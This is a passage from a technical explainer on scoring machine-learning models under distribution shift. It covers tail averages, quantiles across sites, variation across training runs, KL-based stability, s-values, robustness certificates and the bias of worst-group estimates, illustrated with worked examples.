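The 90% quantile makes B look five times better than A, because nine of B's ten segments have an error rate of 2% and the quantile does not depend on the tenth segment's error rate. At the 95% quantile, the order reverses. As α decreases, the tail average rises without such a jump from the ordinary mean at α = 100% to the worst-group score, which it reaches once α is no larger than the worst group's share.

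The shortcut of averaging every unit at or above the quantile works when no probability sits exactly at the quantile, as Li and colleagues state. B's segments violate this condition. With α at 20%, the quantile is 2% and all ten segments are at or above it, so the shortcut returns the plain average of 10% instead of 42%. Ties like this are common when the list is short, so the capped weights are safer.

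Failure on a very small group has little effect on a tail average. In the earlier X-ray dataset, the smallest group made up about 0.2% of the images. A tail average over the worst 10% can multiply that group's weight by at most ten, to 2%, so even complete failure on the group would move the score by no more than 2 percentage points. If a particular small group is a concern, it is better to report its score separately. Weighting all groups equally would also increase the small group's influence, but the tail average would no longer describe subpopulations of the original data.

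### Why the tail average covers a range of shifts

A theorem makes exact the link, mentioned earlier, between the tail average and the worst-case subpopulation. Let $P$ be the population behind the test set. Li and colleagues call $Q$ a subpopulation of share at least α if

$$P = aQ + (1-a)Q' \quad \text{for some } a \ge \alpha,$$

where $Q'$ stands for everyone else. The highest expected loss over all such $Q$ equals the tail average, and there are two other ways to write it:

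$$\sup_{Q} \mathbb{E}_Q[L] \;=\; \inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(L-\eta)_+\big]\Big\} \;=\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \text{quantile}_{1-t}\,dt.$$

Here $(L-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which a loss exceeds $\eta$, or zero if it doesn't. The middle expression is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which comes from finance. The right-hand expression averages all the quantiles beyond the $1-\alpha$ level, so the tail average reflects B's tenth segment, unlike the single 90% quantile.

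The proof is short.

1. If $Q$ makes up a share $a$ of $P$, then no kind of unit can be more than $1/a$ times as common in $Q$ as in $P$, and $1/a$ is at most $1/\alpha$. Conversely, any mix that keeps to the cap of $1/\alpha$ is a subpopulation of share α.
2. Take any number $\eta$. The expected loss in $Q$ is at most $\eta + \mathbb{E}_Q[(L-\eta)_+]$, and because of the cap this is at most $\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}_P[(L-\eta)_+]$. Every $\eta$ therefore gives an upper limit on the loss in every subpopulation that large.
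3. The lowest of these limits comes from setting $\eta$ to the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile. The subpopulation that consists of the worst α share of units reaches it exactly.

In the bus example, the worst 20% of the ten predictions are the two that were wrong by 5 and 37 minutes, with a mean error of 21 minutes. Setting $\eta = 5$ in the formula leaves a single excess of 32 minutes, which gives 5 + (1/0.2) × 32/10 = 21. A poorer choice of $\eta$ gives a looser upper limit, such as 23 minutes for $\eta = 2$ or 23.5 for $\eta = 10$. The evaluator can therefore search over $\eta$ alone, without listing the subpopulations.

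Duchi and Namkoong place the tail average at one end of a family of worst-case scores. The others raise the excess losses to a power before averaging, so the largest ones count for more. Duchi and Namkoong also note that each of these scores is a worst-case mixture of tail averages at different values of α. The tail average is the easiest to explain to someone who has to act on the result, because α is a share of the population.

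### Quantiles and tails across sites

The evaluator wants to know how the model will perform at a new site that has contributed no data. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) treats the tested sites and future ones as random draws from the same distribution, for instance over candidate hospitals. The model's expected loss therefore varies randomly with the site drawn, and the 90% quantile of that loss is a limit it will stay within at nine sites out of ten.

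They propose this quantile as a midpoint between the mean over sites and the worst site. A good mean is compatible with very poor results at many sites, and they argue that preparing for the worst site leads to overly cautious models, since the worst case is unlikely to occur. At the 50% level the quantile is the median, which matches the mean if the two happen to coincide, and at the 100% level it is the worst case. (They write α for the level itself, so their α of 0.9 goes with a tail share of 10%.)

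With ten sites, the raw data contain nothing beyond the largest observed loss. Eastwood and colleagues smooth the observed losses by placing a bell curve around each one, which extends the estimated distribution past the worst tested site. The width of the curves determines how far it extends, so choosing a width means assuming how bad untested sites can be. As the level approaches 100%, the estimate goes to infinity.

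A quantile is suitable if a bad result at one site in ten is acceptable, however bad it is. If the severity of that result matters, the tail average over sites is the better score, as in the earlier example of the 2% quantile for model B.

Either score can single out a site for the wrong reason. Londschien splits the mean squared error at site $e$ into two parts,

$$R_e = \mu_e^2 + \sigma_e^2,$$

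where $\mu_e$ is the average error at the site, with its sign, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the errors around that average. Suppose a model's predictions of taxi journey times are 3 minutes too short on average in one district, with a variance of 1, and correct on average in another, with a variance of 16. The mean squared errors are 10 and 16. The second district enters the tail first, although the model has no systematic fault there and the journeys may just be hard to predict.

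Londschien's remedy, designed for training, takes the tail average over $\mu_e^2$ alone and the ordinary average over $\sigma_e^2$. An evaluator can report the same two parts. The total is the right measure of what users experience, because passengers in the unpredictable district do get worse predictions. The tail average over $\mu_e^2$ is more informative for deciding whether the model has failed to adapt to a place.

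### The trap in right-or-wrong scoring

The theorem holds for single cases too, and with a loss of 0 or 1 it gives a useless score. Suppose a model errs on a share $\varepsilon$ of cases. Sorted worst first, the list begins with a share $\varepsilon$ of ones, and the rest are zeros. If α is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the worst α share contains only errors and the tail average is 1. If α is larger, errors fill a fraction $\varepsilon/\alpha$ of the tail. So

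$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right),$$

which Zhai and colleagues prove for any classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input.

A and B both err on 10% of cases, so each has a tail average of 50% over the worst 20% of cases and 100% over the worst 10%. This kind of tail average never reverses the ranking of two models by error rate, but it can give them the same score when their error rates differ. For example, models with error rates of 12% and 30% both score 100% at α = 10%. Reporting this tail average alongside accuracy therefore adds no information.

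Zhai and colleagues show that minimising the tail average in training also gains nothing, because the classifier with the lowest average error already has the lowest tail average. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) had already linked worst-case error to ordinary error for a broader class of shifts, those within a set f-divergence of the original distribution.

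When the unit is a single case, the worst subpopulation consists of the cases the model got wrong. Every imperfect model has such a subpopulation, but a real change in conditions rarely brings in only the patients a model misdiagnoses, without similar patients it diagnoses correctly.

The formula doesn't apply to a graded loss, because errors then differ in size. The bus errors were already graded. For a classifier, the evaluator can use the log loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the right answer. Suppose two classifiers are each wrong on 10% of cases. If one gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 whenever it is wrong and the other gives it 0.01, their tail averages over the worst 10% are 0.92 and 4.6. The evaluator learns that the second model is very confident when it is wrong. A loss based on consequences, such as the cost of each error or the delay it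 causes, would also work.

But a graded loss doesn't necessarily separate A from B. If both models are 90% confident in every answer, their log losses on individual cases have the same distribution, and so the same tail. Mislabelled cases are another problem, because a model that is confidently right about one gets a very high loss.

What separates A from B is conditional risk, the expected loss for cases that share given attributes $Z$:

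$$\mu(z) = \mathbb{E}[\,\text{loss} \mid Z = z\,].$$

Averaging the losses within each value of $Z$ before sorting replaces zeros and ones with error rates. With the segment as $Z$, every case in B's tenth segment has a conditional risk of 0.82, and the average over the worst 10% of cases is 82% for B and 10% for A. The evaluator observes only individual losses, not $\mu(z)$, and has to estimate $\mu(z)$ when few cases share the same attributes.

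Zhai and colleagues avoid the trap in training differently, by using a model that picks one of several classifiers at random for each prediction. Suppose five classifiers each have 90% accuracy, and at least four of the five are right on every case. Each case then has at most a 0.2 chance of a wrong answer, so the average error over the worst 10% of cases falls from 1, for a single classifier, to 0.2. Average accuracy is still 90%, and users receive as many wrong answers as before, but no case is certain to go wrong. This is fairer if the same person comes back repeatedly, but it makes no difference to someone who acts on a single answer.

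### Which attributes to use

The choice of $Z$ determines how demanding the tail score is. Adding attributes to $Z$ never lowers the tail average, because an evaluator can still describe every subpopulation that the original attributes could describe. Suppose the records for model B pool the tenth segment with one of the others. The pooled segment holds 20% of cases and has an error rate of 42%, so B's tail average over the worst 10% drops from 82% to 42% even though the model hasn't changed.

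Li and colleagues describe a range of choices for $Z$. The least demanding is a single variable such as age. The most demanding is the whole input together with the correct label, which brings back the trap when answers are scored as right or wrong. In between are demographic variables, facts about the task such as the length of a prompt, and even a written description of the input.

A sensible $Z$ contains attributes whose mix could plausibly change once the model is in use, such as patient age or scanner make. It can also include the correct label if label shift is a concern, as when pneumonia becomes more common in winter. The model's output is a poor choice, because a subpopulation such as "cases the model scored between 0.4 and 0.6" does not correspond to a change in the world.

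The theorem covers only changes in how common the values of $Z$ are, and assumes that the expected loss for a given value of $Z$ stays the same. A tail over age and education in California would therefore not have covered the income model's move to Puerto Rico, because it left out English ability. Leaving out an attribute can make the tail score too optimistic, and readers can't detect this from the score alone.

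The choice of tail share, α, also needs a justification. For warfarin, Li and colleagues suppose that one wants good predictions for patients aged 50 or over of every race. The smallest of those groups makes up 5% of the data, so they set α to 5%, which also protects every other group of that size. They add that α should depend on the amount of data relative to the complexity of $Z$.

### Training runs

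Someone who retrains a model every month, or who wants to recommend a training method to others, may want a tail score computed over training runs. A developer who will deploy a single trained model can test that model directly and has less use for this score.

In the largest study of the question, *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments. Each consisted of 100 training runs that differed only in their random seed, for 18,600 runs in total. Image classifiers were used in 28 of the experiments, and the other 158 used four kinds of forecasting model on data about traffic, weather and the temperature of electricity transformers. Most of the analyses cover 122 experiments, including all 28 on images and 94 on forecasting.

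They measure the spread of each set of 100 scores with the range and standard deviation, and use skewness to check whether one tail of the distribution is longer than the other. To measure the tail, they count outliers with Tukey's fences. If $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the 25th and 75th percentiles, a run is an outlier when its score is below $Q_1 - 1.5(Q_3 - Q_1)$ or above $Q_3 + 1.5(Q_3 - Q_1)$.

They rejected CVaR because it depends on the centre and scale of a distribution, and they wanted to compare image accuracy with forecasting error, which have different units. An outlier count has no unit. Their objection is sound for comparisons between tasks, but it does not apply to the usual choice between two models, where both are scored with the same measure on the same test data.

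The results below are for forecasts of transformer temperature 720 steps ahead on one dataset, ETTm1. Lower error is better, and a bad outlier is a run with an unusually high error.

| Model | Mean error | Standard deviation | Range | Bad outliers in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMixer | 0.4412 | 0.0012 | 0.0072 | 1 |
| NLinear | 0.4510 | 0.0003 | 0.0023 | 14 |
| iTransformer | 0.4582 | 0.0015 | 0.0068 | 2 |
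| Autoformer | 0.5028 | 0.0123 | 0.0586 | 1 |

NLinear, a simple linear model, is the most consistent of the four by standard deviation and the least consistent by outlier count. Autoformer's standard deviation is forty times NLinear's, but it has a single bad outlier. The two measures rank the models differently because the outlier fences depend on the middle half of each model's own runs, so when most runs are nearly identical, even a tiny departure counts as an outlier.

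The count does not measure harm. NLinear's error varies by 0.0023 across runs, so its worst run had an error of at most 0.4533, well below Autoformer's mean error. A tail average over runs would therefore put NLinear ahead of Autoformer at every α.

Bad runs do matter on ETTh2, another of the temperature datasets. At 336 steps, NLinear had a slightly lower mean error than iTransformer (0.4277 against 0.4328), but its errors covered a range of 0.0608, and their skewness of 8.4 places nearly all of that range above the mean. These figures imply that NLinear's worst run had an error of about 0.48, while iTransformer's worst was no higher than 0.44. An evaluator would pick NLinear for its mean error but iTransformer to avoid a bad retraining, although a single run in a hundred is weak evidence.

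In the forecasting results, spread and outliers often favored different models. Coakley and Gundersen compared 138 pairs of models of different sizes on the same data. The smaller model had the lower standard deviation in 111 pairs, but the larger one had fewer bad outliers in 78 pairs, the smaller had fewer in 47, and 13 were tied. They attribute these patterns mostly to the models at the extremes of size, Autoformer and NLinear, since the two models of intermediate size came out about even. They also cite work by Turan and colleagues on older kinds of classifier, in which ranking by the mean plus or minus two standard deviations and ranking by the 97.5% quantile had a 94% probability of giving different top threes.

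A tail score over runs adds nothing to the mean and standard deviation if the scores are normally distributed, because the average of the worst 10% is then always 1.755 standard deviations worse than the mean. Coakley and Gundersen found that 71 of the 122 distributions failed a test of normality, but only 39 departed substantially from normality, and 37 of those came from forecasting. The mean and standard deviation would therefore have been enough for most of their image classifiers.

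They conclude that mean performance does not predict robustness, which they measure here by the range. Their figures support this better for images than for forecasting. The correlation between mean error and range was 0.21 (p = 0.29) among the image classifiers. Among the forecasting models it was 0.42, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, so models with lower error also tended to vary less. Autoformer probably accounts for part of that correlation, because it had the highest mean error in all 24 combinations of dataset and horizon and the widest range in 23 of them.

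With so many tests, some will look significant by luck. Coakley and Gundersen therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which raises the bar according to the number of tests in a family. Several results did not survive it:

- Larger image models had fewer outliers than smaller ones of a different design (30 comparisons against 12, p = 0.004 before correction).
- The rank correlation between mean error and range for images was 0.375, and its p-value rose from 0.049 to 0.099.
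- Distributions that failed the normality test were in the majority overall, and the p-value for this rose from 0.042 to 0.084.

The last of these tests oddly compared the share of non-normal distributions with one half. If every distribution were normal, only about one in twenty would fail a normality test at the 5% level. Twelve of the 28 image distributions failed, far more than expected by chance, though fewer than half.

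Among the remaining results, forecasting models averaged 2.8 bad outliers per 100 runs, compared with 1.0 for image classifiers trained from scratch. The choice of architecture explains much of this gap. NLinear alone produced 135 of the 266 bad outliers in forecasting, while iTransformer averaged only about 1.1 per 100 runs. NLinear's outliers were also often as harmless as those in the table. Coakley and Gundersen attribute the gap to the tasks themselves and suggest that forecasting research has produced fewer methods for stabilising training.

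All of these runs were scored on ordinary test data, and Coakley and Gundersen acknowledge that they leave distribution shift to future work. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT, and the tail of their scores on the ordinary test set would have looked harmless despite the spread on HANS. An evaluator concerned about both retraining and shift should score every copy on a stress test, or on its own worst segments, and take the tail of those scores.

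## Measuring how much change a model withstands

To compute a tail average, an evaluator must first decide how small a subpopulation to allow for. This choice changes model B's tail average from 18% at a tail share of 50% to 82% at a tail share of 10%. Few people know which share to pick. They may find it easier to name an error rate that would make the model unusable, such as 30%, and then look for the smallest shift that pushes the model's error above it.

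Benchmarks usually choose the shifts in advance and measure the error that results, rather than measuring how much shift a model withstands. *ControlledShifts* (2026), which tests models that predict trajectories, reports the ratio between a model's error under each shift and its error with no shift. The paper calls this ratio "stability", but it differs from the stability measure described here.

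### The smallest damaging shift

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define the stability of a system as the size of the smallest shift that raises its expected loss to a limit $y$. If $P$ is the tested distribution and $R$ is the loss, then

$$I_y(P) = \inf_Q \big\{ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) \;:\; \mathbb{E}_Q[R] \ge y \big\}.$$

The size of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a list of segments with old shares $p_g$ and new shares $q_g$, it is

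$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_g q_g \ln\frac{q_g}{p_g}.$$

Each case in the new mix belongs to a segment whose share has changed by some factor. The size of the shift is the logarithm of that factor, averaged over cases drawn at random from the new mix. It is 0 if the mix has not changed and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

B's error rate is $2\% + 80\% \times w$, where $w$ is the tenth segment's share, so it reaches 30% when $w$ is 35%. The other nine segments then share the remaining 65%. They all have the same error rate, so the cheapest way to make room is to shrink them in equal proportion. The divergence is

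$$0.35 \ln\frac{0.35}{0.10} + 0.65 \ln\frac{0.65}{0.90} \approx 0.4385 - 0.2115 = 0.227 \text{ nats}.$$

Namkoong and colleagues link their measure to large deviations theory, the mathematics of unlikely averages, which helps interpret the number. If we draw 20 cases at random from the original population, the probability that at least 35% of them come from the tenth segment is at most $e^{-20 \times 0.227}$, or about 1%. For 100 cases the bound is about one in seven billion. A large random sample would therefore almost never have such a mix, though a new contract with one big customer could produce it.

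Here $R$ is the conditional risk of each segment. Namkoong and colleagues also use conditional risk when they evaluate classifiers, conditioning on demographic and health attributes. If $R$ were the raw right-or-wrong loss, A and B would tie again at 0.154 nats, the size of the shift that triples the share of wrong answers.

### Why the worst shift is exponential

Searching over every possible $Q$ looks hopeless, but the problem has a dual form with a single unknown:

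$$I_y(P) = \sup_{\lambda \ge 0}\big\{\lambda y - \ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda R}]\big\}.$$

To see why, take any $\lambda \ge 0$ and let $Q_\lambda$ be the mix that multiplies the frequency of each case by $e^{\lambda R}$ and then rescales so that the frequencies add up to 1. For every other mix $Q$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q_\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Q[R] - \ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda R}].$$

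The first term on the right is never negative. If $Q$ breaks the limit, $\mathbb{E}_Q[R]$ is at least $y$, so the divergence of $Q$ is at least $\lambda y - \ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda R}]$. The mix $Q_\lambda$ whose mean loss is exactly $y$ has a divergence equal to that bound, so no mix that breaks the limit is closer to the original.

The exponential comes from the logarithm in the divergence. Moving a small amount of weight from one segment to another changes the mean loss, per unit of weight moved, by the difference between their losses. It changes the divergence by the difference between their log ratios, $\ln(q_g/p_g)$. At the mix with the least divergence for a given mean loss, the ratio of the divergence change to the loss change must be the same for every pair of segments, since otherwise further swaps could keep the same mean loss with less divergence. The log ratio is therefore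 linear in the loss, with slope $\lambda$.

For B with a limit of 30%, $\lambda$ is about 1.97. The tenth segment's loss is 0.80 higher than the others', so it becomes $e^{1.97 \times 0.80} \approx 4.8$ times as common as any one of them (35% against 7.2%). The exponential mix keeps every unit, while the worst mix behind a tail average gives equal extra weight to the worst α share of units and drops the rest.

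### The s-value

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, arrived at nearly the same quantity from statistics. They wanted to know whether a finding, such as the positive effect of a treatment, would survive in a different population. For a parameter $\theta$, they define

$$s(\theta, P_0) = \sup_P \exp\{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)\} \quad \text{subject to } \theta(P) = 0.$$

The s-value runs from 0 to 1, and a value close to 1 means a tiny shift could overturn the finding. For a model, let $\theta$ be the margin between the limit and the expected loss, $y - \mathbb{E}[R]$. The s-value is then $e^{-I_y}$, which is about 0.80 for B.

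Gupta and Rothenhäusler also show what drives the number when the limit is close to the average. If $R$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, their result for small shifts gives

$$I_y \approx \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

and for a normal distribution this is exact. Near the average, then, the stability measure contains little beyond the mean and the spread of the conditional risk. Further out, the shape of the tail counts. For B at a limit of 30% the approximation gives 0.35 nats, half as much again as the true 0.227, because B's risk is so lopsided.

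They expect people to use s-values mainly for ranking. For those who want a threshold, they suggest, from experience, treating any s-value above 0.6 as a warning, but they add that the threshold should depend on how much shift one expects. For B, an s-value of 0.6 corresponds to the tenth segment growing from 10% to 50% of cases, which raises the error rate to 42%. B therefore gets the warning if the limit on its error rate is below 42%. Someone who knows that the tenth segment will never exceed 15% of cases could reasonably ignore the warning.

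Shifting everything at once can be too pessimistic, so the paper also defines a directional s-value, in which only the distribution of a chosen variable $E$ changes. It replaces each value by its expectation given $E$, the same step that separated A from B. The paper illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets built to have the same regression slope (0.5) and the same p-value (0.00217). In the first, where points scatter around a straight line, the s-value of the slope is 0.465, but it is 0 if only the distribution of the input changes. In the second, the points follow a curve, so the slope depends on where along the curve the data lie, and the s-value is 0.63 in both cases.

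A 1970s job-training trial with 722 participants is a real example of the same thing. Gupta and Rothenhäusler estimated that the training raised earnings by $820 on average, but found that changing only the mix of ages, or only the mix of education levels, could make the average effect negative. The estimated effect was $1,637 in one part of the trial and −$848 in the rest. The second figure is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, so chance may explain the reversal.

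They use the directional values to decide what data to collect from a new place. If a result is most sensitive to age, for example, it is worth collecting the average age there, which can then be used to reweight the old data to match. In their tests on this trial and on wine ratings, reweighted estimates were mostly closer to the truth than unadjusted ones. An evaluator could do the same with a model's error rate before moving the model to a new hospital.

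### The robustness certificate

Li and colleagues also start from a limit on the loss, but they measure the shift by the size of a subpopulation. If $W_\alpha$ is the tail average of the conditional risk at tail share α and $\bar\ell$ is the highest acceptable loss, the certificate is

$$\alpha^* = \inf\{\alpha : W_\alpha \le \bar\ell\,\}.$$

Every subpopulation larger than $\alpha^*$ stays within the loss limit. A large $\alpha^*$ is bad because even a big part of the population can have a loss above the limit. Li and colleagues call such a model brittle.

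Model B's error rate reaches 30% when the tenth segment's weight is 0.35. That weight is capped at $0.1/\alpha$, so $\alpha^* = 0.1/0.35 \approx 0.29$. B will therefore have an error rate of 30% or less on any group of customers, however chosen by segment, that makes up at least 29% of the population. Model A's tail average is 10% at every $\alpha$, so its $\alpha^*$ is 0.

The table shows how the measures for B change with the limit.

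| Limit on the error rate | Share of the tenth segment at the limit | Stability (nats) | s-value | α* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 20% | 0.044 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 35% | 0.227 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 42% | 50% | 0.511 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 66% | 80% | 1.363 | 0.26 | 0.125 |
| above 82% | out of reach | infinite | 0 | 0 |

The s-value and $\alpha^*$ both have the form $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the size of the smallest damaging shift. For the s-value, size is the *average* log ratio of new to old frequency, and for $\alpha^*$ it is the *largest*. An average can't exceed the maximum, so $\alpha^*$ is never above the s-value.

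The two measures can still rank models in opposite orders. Take a third model with an error rate of 31% in three segments and 1% in seven, which also averages 10%. To reach 30%, nearly 97% of its cases must come from the three bad segments. By the KL measure, that is a much larger shift than B needs, 1.03 nats against 0.227. But each bad segment only has to become 3.2 times as common, compared with 3.5 times for B, so the third model has the slightly worse certificate, at 0.31. $\alpha^*$ is the better fit when the concern is that the model will serve one slice of the present population, such as a single clinic's patients. For a mix that drifts over time, the KL measure seems more sensible, since it accounts for how much the whole mix has to change.

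### What an infinite value covers

No mix of the ten segments gives model A an error rate above 10%, so no $Q$ raises its error to the 30% limit, and its stability at that limit is infinite. The corresponding case in Gupta and Rothenhäusler's work is a variable that takes only positive values. Its mean stays positive under any reweighting, so its s-value is 0.

A's infinite stability applies only to reweighting of the tested segments. The search excludes any new segment, because the KL divergence is infinite for a mix that contains a segment missing from the original. It also holds each segment's error rate fixed. The result depends on which attributes define the segments, too. Splitting A's segments by age might reveal groups with a 60% error rate, which would make its stability finite.

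Comparing the measured size of a shift with a finite stability value can rule out trouble from a changed mix, but it can't establish that there is any. Any shift in the mix smaller than 0.227 nats leaves B's error rate below 30%, but a larger one doesn't necessarily push it above 30%. If one of the nine good segments supplied every case, the divergence would be 2.3 nats, ten times B's stability, and the error rate would fall to 2%. Two papers on monitoring models in use report this problem with real data. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), on models for tabular data, describes shifts in income and hospital-readmission data that did not reduce accuracy. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) calls measured input shift unsigned, because a new scanner or stain registers whether or not it affects the model's answers.

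### Altering the cases themselves

Some shifts alter the cases themselves, not just their proportions. For example, street noise gets into a speech recording, or an applicant adjusts the figures on a form to qualify for a benefit. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) extends the stability measure so that the smallest damaging change can alter cases as well as reweight them.

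Each tested case $\hat z$ starts with a weight of 1. The search may replace it with an altered case $z$ and give it a new weight $w$, at a cost of

$$\theta_1\, w\, d(z, \hat z) + \theta_2\, \phi(w), \qquad \phi(w) = w\ln w - w + 1.$$

Here $d$ is the squared distance between the altered and original inputs. The label must stay the same, and the weights must average 1. The measure is the lowest mean cost at which the weighted mean loss reaches a limit $r$.

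The parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ set the penalties for altering cases and for reweighting them. As $\theta_1$ goes to infinity, cases can only be reweighted. Because the weights average 1, the mean of $\phi(w)$ is then the KL divergence, and the measure is $\theta_2$ times the earlier stability value. As $\theta_2$ goes to infinity, the weights stay at 1 and only the cases can change. Blanchet and colleagues keep $1/\theta_1 + 1/\theta_2$ constant, so raising the penalty on one kind of change lowers it on the other.

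The dual has the same form as before, with one extra step inside it:

$$\sup_{h \ge 0}\Big\{ h r - \theta_2 \ln \mathbb{E}_P\Big[e^{\,\ell_h(\hat z)/\theta_2}\Big]\Big\}, \qquad \ell_h(\hat z) = \max_z \big\{h\,\ell(z) - \theta_1 d(z,\hat z)\big\}.$$

The search first moves each case to wherever the increase in loss most exceeds the penalty for moving it, and then reweights the cases exponentially. For a neural network, Blanchet and colleagues approximate the first step by repeatedly changing the input slightly in a direction that increases the loss, as in adversarial attacks. If these changes miss the worst alteration, the model will look more stable than it is.

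With right-or-wrong scoring, the inner step has a simple solution. Let $d^*$ be the size of the smallest alteration that makes the model err on a case. Then $\ell_h = (h - \theta_1 d^*)_+$, so only cases with a small $d^*$ are worth altering. Allowing alterations can distinguish models with equal error rates, because a model has lower stability if smaller alterations turn its right answers into errors. It can also make an infinite stability finite, as long as some alteration leads to errors.

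The combined measure produces less extreme worst cases in a toy problem with 200 points in two classes. When Blanchet and colleagues allowed points only to be reweighted, a few points near the boundary between the classes received most of the weight. When they allowed points only to be altered, many moved a long way. When they allowed both and penalized them equally, the changes were moderate.

They then trained a small neural network in three ways to predict whether a Californian earns more than $50,000, using 2,000 people for training and 2,000 for evaluation. Standard training minimised the average loss. Adversarial training minimised the loss on the worst nearby alteration of each training case, minus a penalty for distance. Tilted training minimised $t \ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\ell/t}]$, which gives high losses exponentially more influence. Adversarial and tilted training both produced markedly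 more stable models than standard training. Adversarial training did best when the stability measure put a small penalty on altering cases, and tilted training did best when it put a small penalty on reweighting them. The methods ranked similarly when predicting public health insurance and when predicting deaths among 6,882 Brazilian Covid patients.

That result follows almost directly from how the methods are defined. The adversarial objective contains the same inner maximum as the measure, and the tilted objective is the logarithm of an exponential mean that also appears in the dual. The experiment is a useful check on the computation because it confirms that the measure detects the kinds of robustness these methods train for. It doesn't test whether the more stable models would do better in another state or another year. The limit for the income models was also severe, a log loss of 3.0,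 whereas a model that always predicted 50% would score 0.69.

Blanchet and colleagues also let the search alter one input feature at a time, to find which features a model is most sensitive to. In predicting income, one of the features that most affected both a neural network and a logistic regression was whether the person was recorded as American Indian. The network's accuracy was 82% overall and 72% for the racial group with the lowest accuracy. Adversarial training against changes in that one feature raised the lowest group accuracy more than training against changes in all the racial features. In the Covid data, the sensitive feature was age, and the logistic regression tended to predict survival for the young and death for the old whatever their symptoms. Using a separate model for each age group improved a score that gives survival and death equal weight. Sensitivity to age doesn't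 by itself prove a fault, because age does affect the risk of dying from Covid. Only the breakdown by age group showed that the model relied on age too much.

This flexibility makes the resulting number harder to interpret. A squared distance depends on the units of the inputs, and there is no natural way to weigh changing a person's recorded working hours against doubling the number of people like them. The measure is most useful for comparing models on the same data with the same penalties for each kind of change, preferably over a range of penalties.

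### Choosing a tail share or a loss limit

A tail average and a certificate $\alpha^*$ both come from the same curve, which plots the tail average against the tail share α. The evaluator can either fix α and read off the loss or fix the loss and read off α. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2023) make the same point about KL shifts in slides on *The s-value*, noting that anyone who can compute the worst value within a given amount of shift can find the s-value by binary search.

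A fixed tail share makes sense when the evaluator wants uniformly good performance for every group of at least a certain size. Li and colleagues give the example of subpopulations that make up at least 20% of the data. A fixed share is also safer when there is no clear point at which the loss becomes unacceptable, as with log loss, where most people would struggle to name a tolerable value.

A fixed limit is better when the limit already exists, such as in a contract or a clinical standard, and the size of the coming shift is unknown. Namkoong and colleagues argue that this is the usual situation. They describe choosing a shift size as a long-standing open problem in robustness research, and say that people typically cannot reason on the scale of distribution shifts, whereas a permissible loss is in units that the people running a system already use.

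But stability doesn't distinguish between models whose error rates stay below the limit in every segment. With a limit of 30%, a model whose worst segment has an error rate of 29% gets the same infinite stability as model A, whose worst segment has 10%. A tail average would separate them. The limit also has to be the same for all the models in a comparison. Namkoong and colleagues set it at about twice the average loss of the candidate with the best average in one case study and about three times in the other, which if anything favoured that candidate. They also recomputed stability over a range of limits, which takes little extra work and shows whether the ranking depends on the exact limit.

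Their measure can still be too cautious, as they acknowledge, because it searches for the most harmful mix, and real changes seldom produce that mix. Restricting the shift to attributes whose mix is likely to change helps, as does reporting the worst mix next to the number. A reader told that B fails if the tenth segment grows from 10% to 35% of cases can judge whether that might happen, which is hard to do from 0.227 nats alone.

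## Estimating a tail from limited data

In the examples of models A and B, the error rates were given. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate them, and the tail contains few cases. The worst 5% of a 2,000-case test set is only 100 cases.

An error rate $p$ measured on $m$ cases has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. Suppose a model errs on 10% of all cases and on 30% of the cases in its tail.

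- Average: √(0.1 × 0.9 / 2,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points
- Tail: √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

Measuring the tail as precisely as the average would take about 4,700 tail cases, and therefore a test set of about 93,000. These figures assume the evaluator knows in advance which cases belong to the tail. Usually the evaluator has to identify them from the same test set used to compute the score, which makes the score biased as well as noisy.

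### The lowest of many noisy scores

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 90% in each of twenty groups, and the test set has 50 cases from each group. Each group's score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or 4.24 points. The lowest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected lowest score is 90 − 1.87 × 4.24 ≈ 82%. (The exact binomial calculation gives 81.5%.) In 39% of such test sets, at least one group scores 80% or lower, even though the model is equally accurate in all twenty.

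*Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators* (2022), a paper on measuring fairness in the labour market, explains the bias with Jensen's inequality. The maximum is a convex function, so the expected maximum of several noisy scores is at least as high as the largest true score. The minimum is biased downward for the same reason. A tail average over groups, such as the average of about 83% for the two lowest of the twenty groups, is also biased because it gives the most weight to whichever groups happened to score worst.

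Unequal group sizes make the bias worse. A group of 10 cases has a standard error of 9.5 points, so the lowest score will often come from one of the smallest groups.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that common measures of the gaps between groups exaggerate those gaps. For the variance, they could calculate the bias exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed variance}] = \text{true variance} + \text{average sampling variance}.$$

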